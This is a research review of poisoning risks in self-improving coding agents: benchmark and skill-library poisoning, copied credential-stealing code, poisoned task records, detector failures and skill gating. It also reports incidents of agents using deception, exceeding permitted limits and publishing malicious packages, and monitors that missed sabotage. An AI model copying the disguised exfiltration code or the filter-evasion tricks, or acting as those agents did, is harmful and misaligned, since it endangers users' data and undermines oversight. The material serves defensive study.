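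When Li and colleagues measured single rewrites without selection by score, Llama-3.3-70B preserved 99.9% of the order and gpt-oss-120b only 0.2%. gpt-oss-120b usually replaced most of the table with a comment that the rest was unchanged, and the program saved that comment in place of the data. In complete runs, the mark was still detectable in 62 of 76 final copies whose marked file had changed during the run.

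Asking the model for more general code removed the mark in at least 75% of rewrites. A similar request might remove a planted flaw, but the mark was a harmless ordering, and Li and colleagues didn't test a security instruction. Their result does show that content that doesn't improve the score can survive many rewrites because it is part of something useful.

Agents may also retain little from security feedback unless the system stores it. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code security tests that their code had failed. The agents fixed the code in 85.7% of cases. In new sessions, they introduced the same type of vulnerability 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. None had recorded the fix in its memory. The experiment isn't a direct comparison, since these agents weren't rewriting their scaffolds.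 But it suggests that the certificate flaw lasted because the self-modifying systems had saved it as a standing tool or instruction.

Cleaning the scaffold doesn't clean the programs the agent has already written, which could bring the flaw back. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, reports that agents write vulnerable code more often when the surrounding code is insecure. The average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4% in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, but only 3.4% in new web applications. Telling agents to be careful about security weakened the effect but didn't stop it. Neither study tested the complete loop, in which a contaminated agent fills a project with bad code and a cleaned version later copies it.

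### Reviewers that approved the flaw

Before SICA adopts a change, three language models with different prompts review the proposal, which might serve as a defence against this attack. In the Qwen runs, all three supported disabling certificate checks everywhere, because it improved the benchmark score. They raised objections about complexity and testing, but not security.

In the Sonnet run, SICA's improvement agent called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the bad instruction stayed. Vechev found a similar gap between recognising a flaw and avoiding it. When asked to explain their choices, agents recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases.

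Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, also running on Qwen, with instructions to veto any proposal that raised a security issue. In the first generation, it approved the flaw, reasoning that the change applied only to test environments and that strict checking would make the agent fail there. About half of the solutions to neutral tasks were then insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer rejected a proposal on the grounds that it put benchmark scores ahead of security, and all the solutions were safe.

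The reviewer instead proposed that the agent try a verified connection first and fall back to an unverified one if that failed, which was still weak. An attacker with a false certificate would cause the first attempt to fail, and the program would then connect without checking the certificate. None of the test solutions was insecure after this decision, but the advice could produce a vulnerable program.

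The researchers suggest making a security veto binding regardless of the benchmark score and combining any outside benchmark with a trusted internal one that rewards secure code. Existing scanners should easily find the certificate flaw, because the contaminated agents wrote it openly. Roesner and Kohno expect attackers to respond with subtler flaws, though their own failures suggest those may be harder for an agent to generalise.

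### How strong is the evidence?

The clean runs are strong evidence that the poisoned exercises caused the change. Agents that used the same systems and models with trusted certificates wrote no insecure solutions. The only missing clean runs were Sonnet's in SICA and the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, but Sonnet's clean runs in Hyperagents were safe.

The experiments give a much less precise estimate of how often an attack would succeed. Thirty solutions from one contaminated agent test that agent thirty times, but they count as only one successful attack. In the two unmodified systems, the certificate attack worked in all five runs. If those runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, a true success rate of 55% would still produce five successes out of five 5% of the time. The researchers also chose this flaw because it did well in earlier tests, so the rate for an arbitrary flaw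 is probably lower.

Every exercise in each poisoned benchmark encouraged the same flaw. But an attacker who altered a popular benchmark would probably have to hide a few bad tasks among many ordinary ones, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether that would work. As far as they know, nobody yet uses the three systems to write production code.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, cite the study as evidence that poisoning "even a few training tasks" can create permanent harmful rules. The poisoned benchmarks contained only about five tasks, but none of those tasks were clean, so the study doesn't show that a few bad tasks can outweigh a large, otherwise honest benchmark.

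Shah and Kathrotia recommend treating learned rules as untrusted and recording where they came from. They also advise accepting a change only if it doesn't lower the score on separate validation tasks. This check can catch overfitting that breaks other work. But code with the certificate flaw still fetches the page, so the check wouldn't catch it unless some of those tasks tested security.

Guo and colleagues do include security tests. Their system maintains a library of written security principles and keeps a revision to it only if new runs produce more secure code without much loss of function. They acknowledge that someone could defeat this by contributing tasks whose tests reward insecure code. They suggest requiring improvements on tasks from several contributors, so that no single contributor could get a harmful revision accepted. This would slow how quickly the system learns principles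 that only one group of tasks needs. They haven't tested this defense yet, but they plan to build a set of poisoned tasks and measure how often their system accepts the resulting changes.

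## Can a skill library stay poisoned after the planted skill is removed?

A skill library can stay poisoned after its owner deletes the skill an attacker planted, because the agent may already have copied the harmful code into skills it wrote itself. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues tested this with six models. After they removed the planted skills, three models kept poisoning their libraries at roughly the original rate or faster. In the other three, the rate fell by half or almost to zero. Unlike Roesner and Kohno's attack, which changed the agent's scaffold, this one leaves the scaffold and weights unchanged and spreads only through what the agent reads and saves.

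### Running a planted skill or imitating it

If an agent only runs a planted skill, its owner can end the attack by deleting that file. But an agent may instead imitate the skill, saving and running the harmful code under a new name, which Wu and colleagues call self-poisoning. The attacker's file may then never run, and deleting it leaves the agent's version in the library.

In the main experiment, the agent saw retrieved skills as text and couldn't call them, so it could only imitate them. The results therefore show how often a model copies harmful code when it has to write new code, but not how often it would write new code if it could run the old skill instead.

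### How often the models copied harmful code

Wu and colleagues combined a simple coding agent with Voyager's method of storing and retrieving skills. The library held 232 harmless programming tools and eight planted ones. For each task, the search returned the five closest skills, and the model had to write a reusable tool, which the system then stored. From the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a keyword filter picked 153 as tasks because their descriptions mentioned things like running tests or reading source files.

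Each planted skill did a real job, such as running a project's tests, but it also contained code that collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings and sent them to the attacker. (In the experiment, the passwords were fake and the attacker's server was on the same machine.) A wrapper made this code look like compulsory usage reporting. It included a comment that described the code as required and two other pieces that ran the code whenever the skill loaded or an agent called it.

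The table shows the share of the 153 tasks in which each model wrote and stored a new skill containing the planted pattern. For the control, the researchers removed the wrapper and the harmful code from the planted skills and counted how often the model copied what was left.

| Model | Copied the harmful skills | Copied the harmless versions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | 11.8% |
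| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.3% | 0.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 2.0% |

The five retrieved skills included at least one planted skill in 78.4% of tasks, regardless of the model. DeepSeek copied it in 53.3% of those cases, or 41.8% of all tasks (0.784 × 0.533). gpt-oss-120b copied it in 25.9% of those cases. By the end, each library contained 31 to 64 new harmful skills in addition to the original eight. Almost all of the copies ran and contacted the attacker's server.

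The wrapper caused most of the copying. When the researchers removed it but left the harmful code, DeepSeek's copying rate fell to 11.1%. It copied the harmless versions at a similar rate, 13.7%, so it seems to have treated the harmful code like any other example. An attacker would succeed less often without a wrapper, but there is no evidence here that DeepSeek recognised the code as dangerous.

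The choice of tasks also raised the rates. DeepSeek copied the planted skills in 25.8% of all 500 problems. Among the selected tasks, it copied them in 84% of those from the testing tool pytest, which closely matched the planted tools, but in none of those from the algebra library SymPy.

An attacker can exploit this by changing only the names and descriptions of the planted skills to suit one kind of work. Qwen had the highest rate, 86.7% on pytest tasks, but that is 13 of only 15 tasks, and it copied the harmless versions in 7 of the same 15.

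### Five rounds after the attacker leaves

To see whether copies could keep the attack going, Wu and colleagues ran the agent through the same 153 tasks repeatedly. After each round, they replaced a random half of the library, not counting the planted skills, with skills the agent had just written. In one version they kept the planted skills throughout, and in the other they removed them after the first round and ran five more.

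After the planted skill was removed, Qwen's self-poisoning rate roughly doubled to 68%. Gemma's rose by about 5 percentage points to 29.4%, and Devstral's stayed roughly level. The rate halved by the fifth round for gpt-oss-120b and collapsed almost immediately for DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The kind of tool each model wrote mattered more than its willingness to copy, which can't explain these results because DeepSeek had copied the planted skills most often. Qwen and Gemma wrote general tools that the search kept returning for unrelated tasks, and about 65% of their later tasks had a harmful copy among the five retrieved skills. DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote narrow tools for particular problems, and the search returned none of their harmful copies in the 765 later tasks.

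This creates an awkward trade-off for designers, because the generic style that Voyager's instructions ask for also helps a harmful copy spread.

The experiment probably replaced skills faster than most real libraries would. Replacing half the entries each round leaves only about 3% of the original harmless tools after five rounds (0.5^5). With the planted skills still present, DeepSeek's rate didn't grow when the researchers replaced a quarter of the library per round, levelled off at about 53% when they replaced half, and reached 60.1% and was still rising when they replaced three quarters. An owner who keeps a large stock of reviewed tools and adds new ones slowly should therefore be safer than these results suggest.

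### When copies multiply and when they die out

Wu and colleagues write the average number of new copies that each copy leads to in the next round as a product:

new copies per copy = retrievals × chance of copying × chance of being kept

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search returns each copy of a harmful skill for six tasks per round, the model copies it into a new skill 40% of the time, and the library keeps half of those new skills. Each copy then leads to 6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 new ones. If the library starts with ten copies and each round's new copies replace the old ones, it will hold about 25 after five rounds (10 × 1.2^5). If the search returns each copy for only four tasks, each leads to 0.8 new ones, and the library will hold about three after five rounds instead of 25.

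In this calculation, existing copies can keep multiplying without the planted skill, so deleting it can't stop the growth. Deleting most of the copies may not be enough either. If each copy produces an average of 1.2 new ones, a single surviving copy has about a 31% chance of starting a line that never dies out. With ten surviving copies, the chance is about 98%. Both figures assume that copying events are independent and follow a Poisson distribution. Growth eventually slows because the library and the list of retrieved skills have limited space.

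This explains how spread can continue, but it predicted the experiment's results poorly. From measurements in the initial round, Wu and colleagues estimated that each copy would produce between 1.3 and 7.3 new copies, depending on the model, so all six models should have shown growth. Only Qwen's and Gemma's rates grew, by about 15% and 4% per round. DeepSeek's rate fell by more than half per round, despite an estimate of 5.5.

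The main problem was the estimate of how often the copies would be retrieved. The researchers had added each copy to the original library by itself and counted the tasks for which it would be retrieved. In the actual runs, the copies competed with one another and with the model's other new tools for the same five retrieval slots. The models' tendency to copy was not the problem, since Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss-120b copied their own harmful skills 1.34 to 1.44 times as often as the planted ones.

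Forecasts for whole networks of agents need the same caution. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that pass from agent to agent, uses a similar threshold and projects a spread of 21 to 32, where anything above 1 means an outbreak. The projection combines the attack's measured success rate with the assumptions that every agent has five active contacts and that owners clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle. Real agents might compete or differ in ways that the model leaves out.

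### How close the tests were to ordinary use

Wu and colleagues repeated the single-round attack in two production coding agents, Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands, with DeepSeek as the model. The overall rates were similar to those of the simple agent, and all three agents reached 60% on the pytest tasks when the planted descriptions matched. One passage in the paper mentions six production agents, but the paper describes experiments with only these two, and six is the number of models.

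These runs don't show that either product is vulnerable as installed. The researchers chose the five skills for each task in advance, inserted them into the agent's context and had it write a new tool every time. In Claude Code, they also turned off permission prompts. Claude Code doesn't normally store a new tool after every task. Hermes Agent, which creates skills as it works, is closer to the loop in the experiment, but it wasn't tested.

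The planted code is realistic. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a malicious calculator skill that contains the same remote-access code as a malicious Python package, with only the attacker's address changed. An attacker also doesn't need to plant many such skills. When Wu and colleagues planted one skill instead of eight, DeepSeek still poisoned itself in 19.6% of tasks. The wrapper around the code is less realistic. Wu and colleagues designed it to encourage copying, and they present it as a new kind of attack, not one already in use.

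### What scanners missed and a warning prevented

Wu and colleagues ran four existing kinds of detector on the planted skills and the copies the agents wrote. The last column shows how many of the agents' harmless skills each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Planted skills caught | Agents' copies caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bandit, a scanner for Python code | 100% | 85% | 19% |
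| Bandit, after a small change to the attack | 25% | 7% | 19% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt Guard, a detector of hidden instructions | 100% | 11% | 43% |

The list of names contained every name the attacker had used, but it failed because the agents gave their copies new names. Bandit did well only because it detected one common way of sending data over the internet. It missed most of the copies when the researchers used a different function for the same job. Among the skills the agents wrote themselves, Prompt Guard flagged harmless ones about four times as often as harmful ones.

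A filter written for this attack kept every copy of the harmful code out of the library, but the code still contacted the attacker's server in 49 of the 153 tasks because the agent ran each tool before the filter decided whether to save it. An attacker could also get past the filter by renaming one function.

A short warning in the agent's standing instructions worked much better. Wu and colleagues call it a counter-prompt. It explains that supposedly mandatory code in a retrieved skill may be a sign of tampering, and tells the model to copy only what the task needs. In the main attack, it cut self-poisoning to at most 1.8% for every model. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one of Devstral's 15 pytest tasks. Rates stayed low over five rounds, and none of the models completed significantly fewer tasks.

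The warning has to be specific. When the researchers replaced it with general advice to be careful, DeepSeek still poisoned itself in about 30% of tasks. The full warning kept the rate at or below 1.3% against several rewritten wrappers, including one in which every name was new. But nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows its exact text and designs a wrapper to defeat it. It is also unclear whether the warning would prevent the plain copying that DeepSeek did in 11.1% of tasks without any wrapper. The researchers therefore also propose a stricter measure, which keeps agent-written skills out of the search until a curator has signed them.

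### Clean-looking skills from bad records

A harmful skill can enter a library even if the attacker never submits one. Some agents use a model to read records of past tasks, pick out steps that look reusable and write them up as skills. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed bad records to two such systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill. In their threat model, the attacker can add a record, for example through a shared collection, but can't edit the skill library directly.

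The 65 poisoned records presented a harmful step as a normal part of the job, for example by calling the transfer of private data to an outside address a "backup". A judge model flagged 98.5% of these records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX wrote from them. With Anything2Skill, the rate fell from 100% for the records to 44.4% for the skills. Anything2Skill produced skills from only 27 of the 65 records, and from none of the matching records that described the harm openly.

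The drop for SkillX probably overstates how well the process hides harm. SkillX turned the 65 records into 264 skills, about four per record, and some may not contain the harmful step. A separate test gives better evidence that harmful skills can be disguised. The judge flagged 11 of 30 skills when it was given only their content, but 3 of 30 when it was also given their innocent-sounding names and descriptions.

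Ying and colleagues then deleted the original records and tested whether the attack still worked. SkillX chose a skill that counted as harmful in 10 of 25 tasks before the deletion and in 8 afterwards, which is the basis for the paper's claim that 80% of attacks persist. The deletion didn't change the skill library, so the difference of two tasks may reflect variation in the model's choices. The result shows clearly that deleting a record doesn't delete the skills made from it, but 25 tasks are too few to estimate a precise rate.

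Nobody ran the skills in these tests. A task counted as a successful attack if a pattern search or the same judge flagged the chosen skill, so a harmful skill that both missed didn't count. In a larger test, SkillX chose a flagged skill for 18 of 32 tasks aimed at the attack and for 3 of 15 ordinary ones. But 305 of the 356 skills in that library came from poisoned records, far more than an attacker could expect to achieve. All the results come from one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash.

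The trials of defences were even smaller. A monitor that blocked risky actions stopped all attacks in 15 tasks. Surprisingly, two attacks succeeded when the researchers also removed suspicious skills beforehand. The system had chosen other skills instead, and the monitor's patterns didn't cover what those skills did.

### Repetition and misleading success

Systems that learn from records usually look for patterns that recur, which should protect them from a single bad example. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, measured how many bad records an attacker needs to overcome that protection. They gave batches of 30 records to SkillClaw, which turns many users' sessions into shared skills. In one set of trials, the attacker's instruction entered the resulting skill in 5 of 25 attempts with one bad record, 21 with two, and all 25 with three.

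Across six models and four types of harmful instruction, an attack using three bad records out of 30 succeeded in 546 of 600 trials. It succeeded in 369 of 600 against Trace2Skill, a system that analyses each record separately before merging the lessons. The attack worked best when the records suggested that a task had succeeded because of the harmful step, or failed because the step was missing.

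Chen and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for the attacks, left SkillClaw's optional quality checks off, and examined only the text of the skills after one round of learning. Their results therefore show how easily a bad instruction can enter a skill, but not whether an agent would follow it or whether it would last. In a small trial, they required support from at least three separate users before a pattern could become a skill. This blocked all 25 attempts from a single source, though an attacker with several convincing accounts might still get through.

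A model can also learn a harmful lesson from records of real successes. For example, deleting a project's output folder before a rebuild is safe if the folder contains only generated files. If several successful records include this step, a model might learn it as a general rule without the condition that made it safe. *SKILLPOISON* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this kind of mistake. The attacker picks real successes in which a certain behaviour was appropriate and adds notes that credit the behaviour for the result. The original task and its outcome are real, so checking whether the task succeeded doesn't detect the attack.

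The attack's success rate ranged from 17.9% to 95.7% across three benchmarks and two learning systems. In the most extreme case, accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell from 78.6% to 3.8%. The attack caused wrong answers on language and coding tests, not security breaches. The attacker selected all 15 records that the system learned from, a much stronger position than supplying three out of 30.

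Zhang and colleagues also retested the two earlier attacks, and the results were much less consistent than the original papers suggest. *SkillJack*'s method produced a complete harmful skill in 3 of 9 attempts on Trace2Skill and in none of 9 on another system, AutoSkill. The method from *When Experience Becomes Instruction* failed in all 18 attempts, although that paper had reported success in most of its trials on Trace2Skill. In *SKILLPOISON*'s main comparison, however, both methods scored above 80% on one benchmark. The success of these attacks evidently depends heavily on the task, the model and the definition of success, so a high rate in one setting is weak evidence of a high rate in another.

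### Finding everything that came from the planted skill

To clean a poisoned library, its owner has to find both the planted skill and the skills derived from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a simpler case, in which an agent's memory contains summaries of earlier records. Deleting a record leaves its summaries in place. If the system has tracked which records each summary came from, it can remove the affected summaries and rebuild them from the remaining records.

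A system like SkillX could keep similar notes, because it writes each skill from identifiable records. Imitation is harder to trace, because the agent in Wu and colleagues' experiment saw five skills at a time and its new tool might have borrowed from any of them or from none. A complete record of the skills each agent saw would therefore identify every skill that might be a copy, including many harmless ones, and someone would still have to check them.

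There is little evidence so far on how well such repairs work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and found few that tried to repair material derived from a bad source, or that checked whether the problem returned once the agent resumed learning. Checking for a return matters because a missed copy can go unused until a task matches its description.

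## Do agents write harmful tools when no one is attacking them?

Agents often write insecure tools when no one is attacking them, and they reuse those tools in tasks where the flaw matters. Most of these flaws look like mistakes the agent made while trying to do its job. They would be intentional if the agent wrote them to serve an aim its owner doesn't share. Counting unsafe tools can't distinguish the two, because a mistake and a deliberate act can produce the same code. No published study appears to show an agent deliberately subverting a tool for its own later use.

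### Tools that don't suit the next task

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents create risks for themselves as they accumulate tools. Each of their 25 test cases paired two similar tasks. The first was an ordinary request that gave the agent a reason to write and store a tool. In the second, the agent could reuse that tool, but carelessness could do damage. In their instructions, the researchers promised a reward for helpful tools and didn't mention security.

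In one case, the agent first had to unpack an archive (a single file that holds many others) into a folder, then unpack another that might contain a file with a name like ../etc/passwd. A tool that accepts such a name can write outside the chosen folder and overwrite a system file. There is no sign of this danger in the first task, and the tool works until someone uses it on an untrusted archive.

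Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent had acted safely in each run, using the run's record and examples of vulnerable code. Across eight models, it marked an average of 65.5% of cases as unsafe. In 34.5% of cases, the tool itself was vulnerable, and in another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check. Inspecting tools before the agent stores them could catch only the vulnerable tools.

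The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, "over 76%", for agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats it. But 76% was the rate for GPT-4o alone, the worst of the eight models. The two Gemini 2.5 models had rates of 56% and 60%.

Even the correct figures are rough. GPT-4o failed in 19 of the 25 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14, a difference too small to rank them reliably, and Gemini was judging its own work. The main results also don't include agents that wrote new code for the second task, so they don't show how much reusing code adds to the risk.

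Five further cases show that a tool can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In one, the agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the same tool on medical records, where the remaining ages and postal codes could still identify patients. In another, the agent was asked to share a promotional poster through a public link, then to send a confidential financial report to board members. Using a tool that creates public links for the second task would expose the report.

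Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would adopt harmful tools from outside, which involves an attacker but still leaves the agent to decide what to adopt. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each one into a tool. The best model refused only 7.28% of the samples, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that agents fail to reject malicious tools nearly 93% of the time. GPT-4o refused one of the 371.

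Part of this result comes from the instructions, which told the models to read mainly the project's description and use the code only for reference. When the researchers told the models to refuse any project that seemed unsafe, the refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could therefore recognise much of the malicious code, but they rarely checked for it unless asked.

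### Newer models and safety reminders

An overlapping team repeated both tests with 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026). The agents reused a stored tool with an unsafe result in 24% to 56% of the 25 cases, or 43% on average, and accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects.

The lower reuse rate doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are safer, because the 2026 test used a slightly different measure from the one in 2025. It counted a case only if the agent reused its stored tool and the outcome was unsafe. Liu and colleagues also report that the rate was zero before the agents could store tools, but that follows from the definition, since an agent without stored tools has nothing to reuse.

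They then added a reminder that the agent's own tools, reused tools and downloaded code could all be unsafe. The table shows the results for five of the ten models they retested.

| Model | Unsafe reuse, before and after the reminder | Malicious projects accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% → 20% | 84% → 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% → 40% | 86% → 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% → 16% | 95% → 3% |
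| Grok 4 | 48% → 32% | 94% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% → 52% | 88% → 87% |

The reminder helped some models a great deal with other people's code, but it usually helped less with their own tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly all the malicious projects after the reminder, yet its record with its own tools didn't change. One possible reason is that planted code looks suspicious once a model searches for it, whereas the agent's own tool may be harmful only because it lacks a check that nobody asked for. Kimi K2's apparent decline is three cases out of 25, so it may be chance.

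Agents make similar mistakes when the tool's purpose is safety. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and stores small programs to check whether an agent's planned actions are safe. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o, more than 20% of these programs on average contained vulnerabilities when first written. The share reached 50% for GPT-4o's tools for connected household devices and similar equipment. A separate auditing agent cut the share for DeepSeek's programming tools from 44.8% to 8.2%, though a language model also counted the vulnerable tools.

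### What agents learn from harmless work

A vulnerable tool usually does damage only when someone exploits it. Agents that learn from ordinary work seem much less likely to store a procedure that does harm by itself. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods. They alternated malicious and ordinary tasks, deleted everything except the skill library, and then gave the agent three new ordinary tasks. On average, the agents did something harmful, such as sending private settings to an outside address, in 13.1% of the new tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with ordinary ones, the rate fell to 1.5%.

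The low rate may not hold everywhere, since Mao and colleagues measured an average of 16% in a separate test of two combinations, before the agents had seen any malicious tasks. But the main comparison suggests that most of the harmful actions came from the malicious tasks. The low rate doesn't contradict the high rates that Shao and colleagues found, because they counted exploitable code, while Mao and colleagues counted harm that the agent itself caused.

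A harmless skill can also make an agent more likely to carry out a harmful request. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models skills from harmless tasks, then asked them to do harmful things. The skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by the same amount. In one example, a model in a simulated home refused to microwave a phone, but did it when given a general skill for handling objects, even though it recognised the danger.

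Refining the skills with feedback from harmless tasks raised the unsafe rate by another 4.9 points over 100 steps. Skills that matched the request had more effect than randomly chosen ones or unrelated text of the same length. An inspector would find nothing wrong with such a skill, but its instructions seem to help the agent complete a task without helping it decide whether it should.

Some self-written changes appear to make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents rewrite their own standing instructions while the agents used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They gave four models the instructions that one agent had written and tested the models against 30 attacks that used hidden commands. The number of successful attacks fell for every model, for example from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B. Many popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety at the time, so the improvement may depend on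 what the agents read.

### Agents that cause harm to finish a task

In July 2026, an agent at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried to place malicious code in an outside open-source project and vouched for it under another identity, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A human maintainer refused the code. Carelessness can't fully explain this incident, though it could explain all the insecure tools described so far. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse and allowed open internet access. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

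The agent used deception to complete the exercise AISI had set. In some runs, faulty instructions had led it to believe that it had to exceed the intended limits to succeed, though it also behaved similarly in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was affecting real people. The incident therefore shows that an agent can use deception to get harmful code into software, but not that this agent had an aim of its own.

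Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first reported that the models seemed to believe the systems were simulated, because the models repeatedly said so in their written reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) withdrew this conclusion and said it should not have relied only on the models' stated beliefs.

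The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on the internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, the stronger signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before. An explicit statement that the system was live did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route.

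Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or tried to evade oversight. It saw hints in Mythos 5's internal activity that the model had doubts it didn't express, but considers this evidence inconclusive. Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR.

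### What would count as deliberate subversion

To show that an agent deliberately subverted its own tool, researchers would need evidence that it could have written a safe version, that it chose a harmful one to serve some aim of its own, and that it later used the tool for that aim. Finding a harmful tool would not be enough, because an agent can also write one by mistake.

The AISI incident comes closest in one respect, because an agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. This material helped them with the same exercise, but the first agent didn't subvert a tool they already relied on. In the experiments on scaffolds and skill libraries, the harmful code began with an attacker's benchmark or planted skill, so those experiments can't show that an agent would choose to subvert its tools.

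Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested related behaviour in simulations. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, they ran 13 models through 400 cases, including some in which a model expands its abilities beyond what it is allowed. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a monitor model missed it. A model's scores on separate tests of motive, ability and evasion predicted its average failure rate with a correlation of 0.84. But Huang and colleagues built each scenario around a particular motive, so their results don't show how often such a motive would arise in ordinary work.

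The lack of a demonstrated case is only weak reassurance, because Shao and colleagues' judge looked for unsafe code and didn't try to determine why the agent wrote it. If an agent had left out a check on purpose, its tool would have counted as one more vulnerable tool.

### Why defences shouldn't depend on motive

A tool that skips a certificate check exposes its users whether the agent forgot the check or removed it deliberately. Another model may load the tool months later without any record of the first agent's reasoning.

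A defence that relies on evidence about a model's motives can also fail when that evidence is misleading. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The cyberattack filters in another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the incident.

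Safe-looking results can be just as misleading. In the run where Roesner and Kohno got a custom backdoor to spread, most of the solutions without it were too badly written to run. Someone who counted only backdoors might have concluded that the agent had deliberately avoided them.

Designers still have to plan for an agent that deliberately writes code to get past known checks. A check that can withstand such an agent should also catch many honest mistakes. It would not catch a sound tool used in the wrong setting, such as the one that left ages and postal codes in medical records, so the owner also needs checks that run when the agent uses a tool.

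Motive matters more after someone finds a harmful tool. If the agent made a mistake, the owner can fix the tool, look for the same mistake elsewhere and add a test for it. If the agent wrote the harmful code deliberately, its other tools may have different flaws, so the owner would have to review everything it wrote and stop using the model until someone understood why it did this.

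## Can inspection stop a harmful tool before it is stored?

Inspection can keep many harmful tools out of a skill library, but not all. Scanners catch most attacks of familiar kinds but often miss harm that depends on context or on several skills being used together. A machine-checked proof can rule out one specific kind of harm, but only if someone has precisely stated the right property to prove. An owner therefore also has to limit what a stored tool can do.

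### Why the moment of storage matters

A bad skill is simplest to reject before anything else depends on it. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much harder it is to repair a skill library later. After each round of tasks, their system turned the agent's records into short written skills, each with a name, a condition for using it and some advice. It then added these skills to the agent's instructions for the next round. A bad skill could therefore mislead the agent and also shape the skills the system wrote next.

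Their remedy, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, sorts skills into three tiers called Cold, Warm and Hot. Every new skill starts in Cold, where the system records it but the agent can't see it. To reach Warm, it has to pass three checks:

1. A program checks that the skill has all the required fields in the right format.
2. The system runs the agent on a separate set of tasks with and without the skill. The skill passes if the success rate doesn't fall.
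3. A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe operations.

Only Hot skills enter the agent's instructions. To choose them, the system starts with an empty set and keeps adding the Warm skill that raises the joint success rate most, until no remaining skill helps. The system judges skills together because two that each work well alone can give conflicting advice.

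### Five rounds with and without the gate

Shang and colleagues tested the gate on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of hard, automatically scored command-line tasks. They used 50 tasks to produce skills and track progress, 14 for the gate's own checks, and 25 for a final test. With just three handwritten skills, the agent solved 46% of the 50 tasks. The table shows the results after the system added its own skills.

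| Round | Solved without the gate | Skills in use | Solved with the gate | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The researchers then deleted eight harmful skills from the final ungated library. The score rose from 50% to 52%, which recovered 14% of the loss since round 3 (1.7 of 12.3 points, before rounding). Deleting those eight and the skills derived from them recovered 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill about conflicts in Git, the version-control program, had led to two more, about merging and rebasing. Both remained after the first deletion, and the agent kept failing four of the seven Git tasks in the final test.

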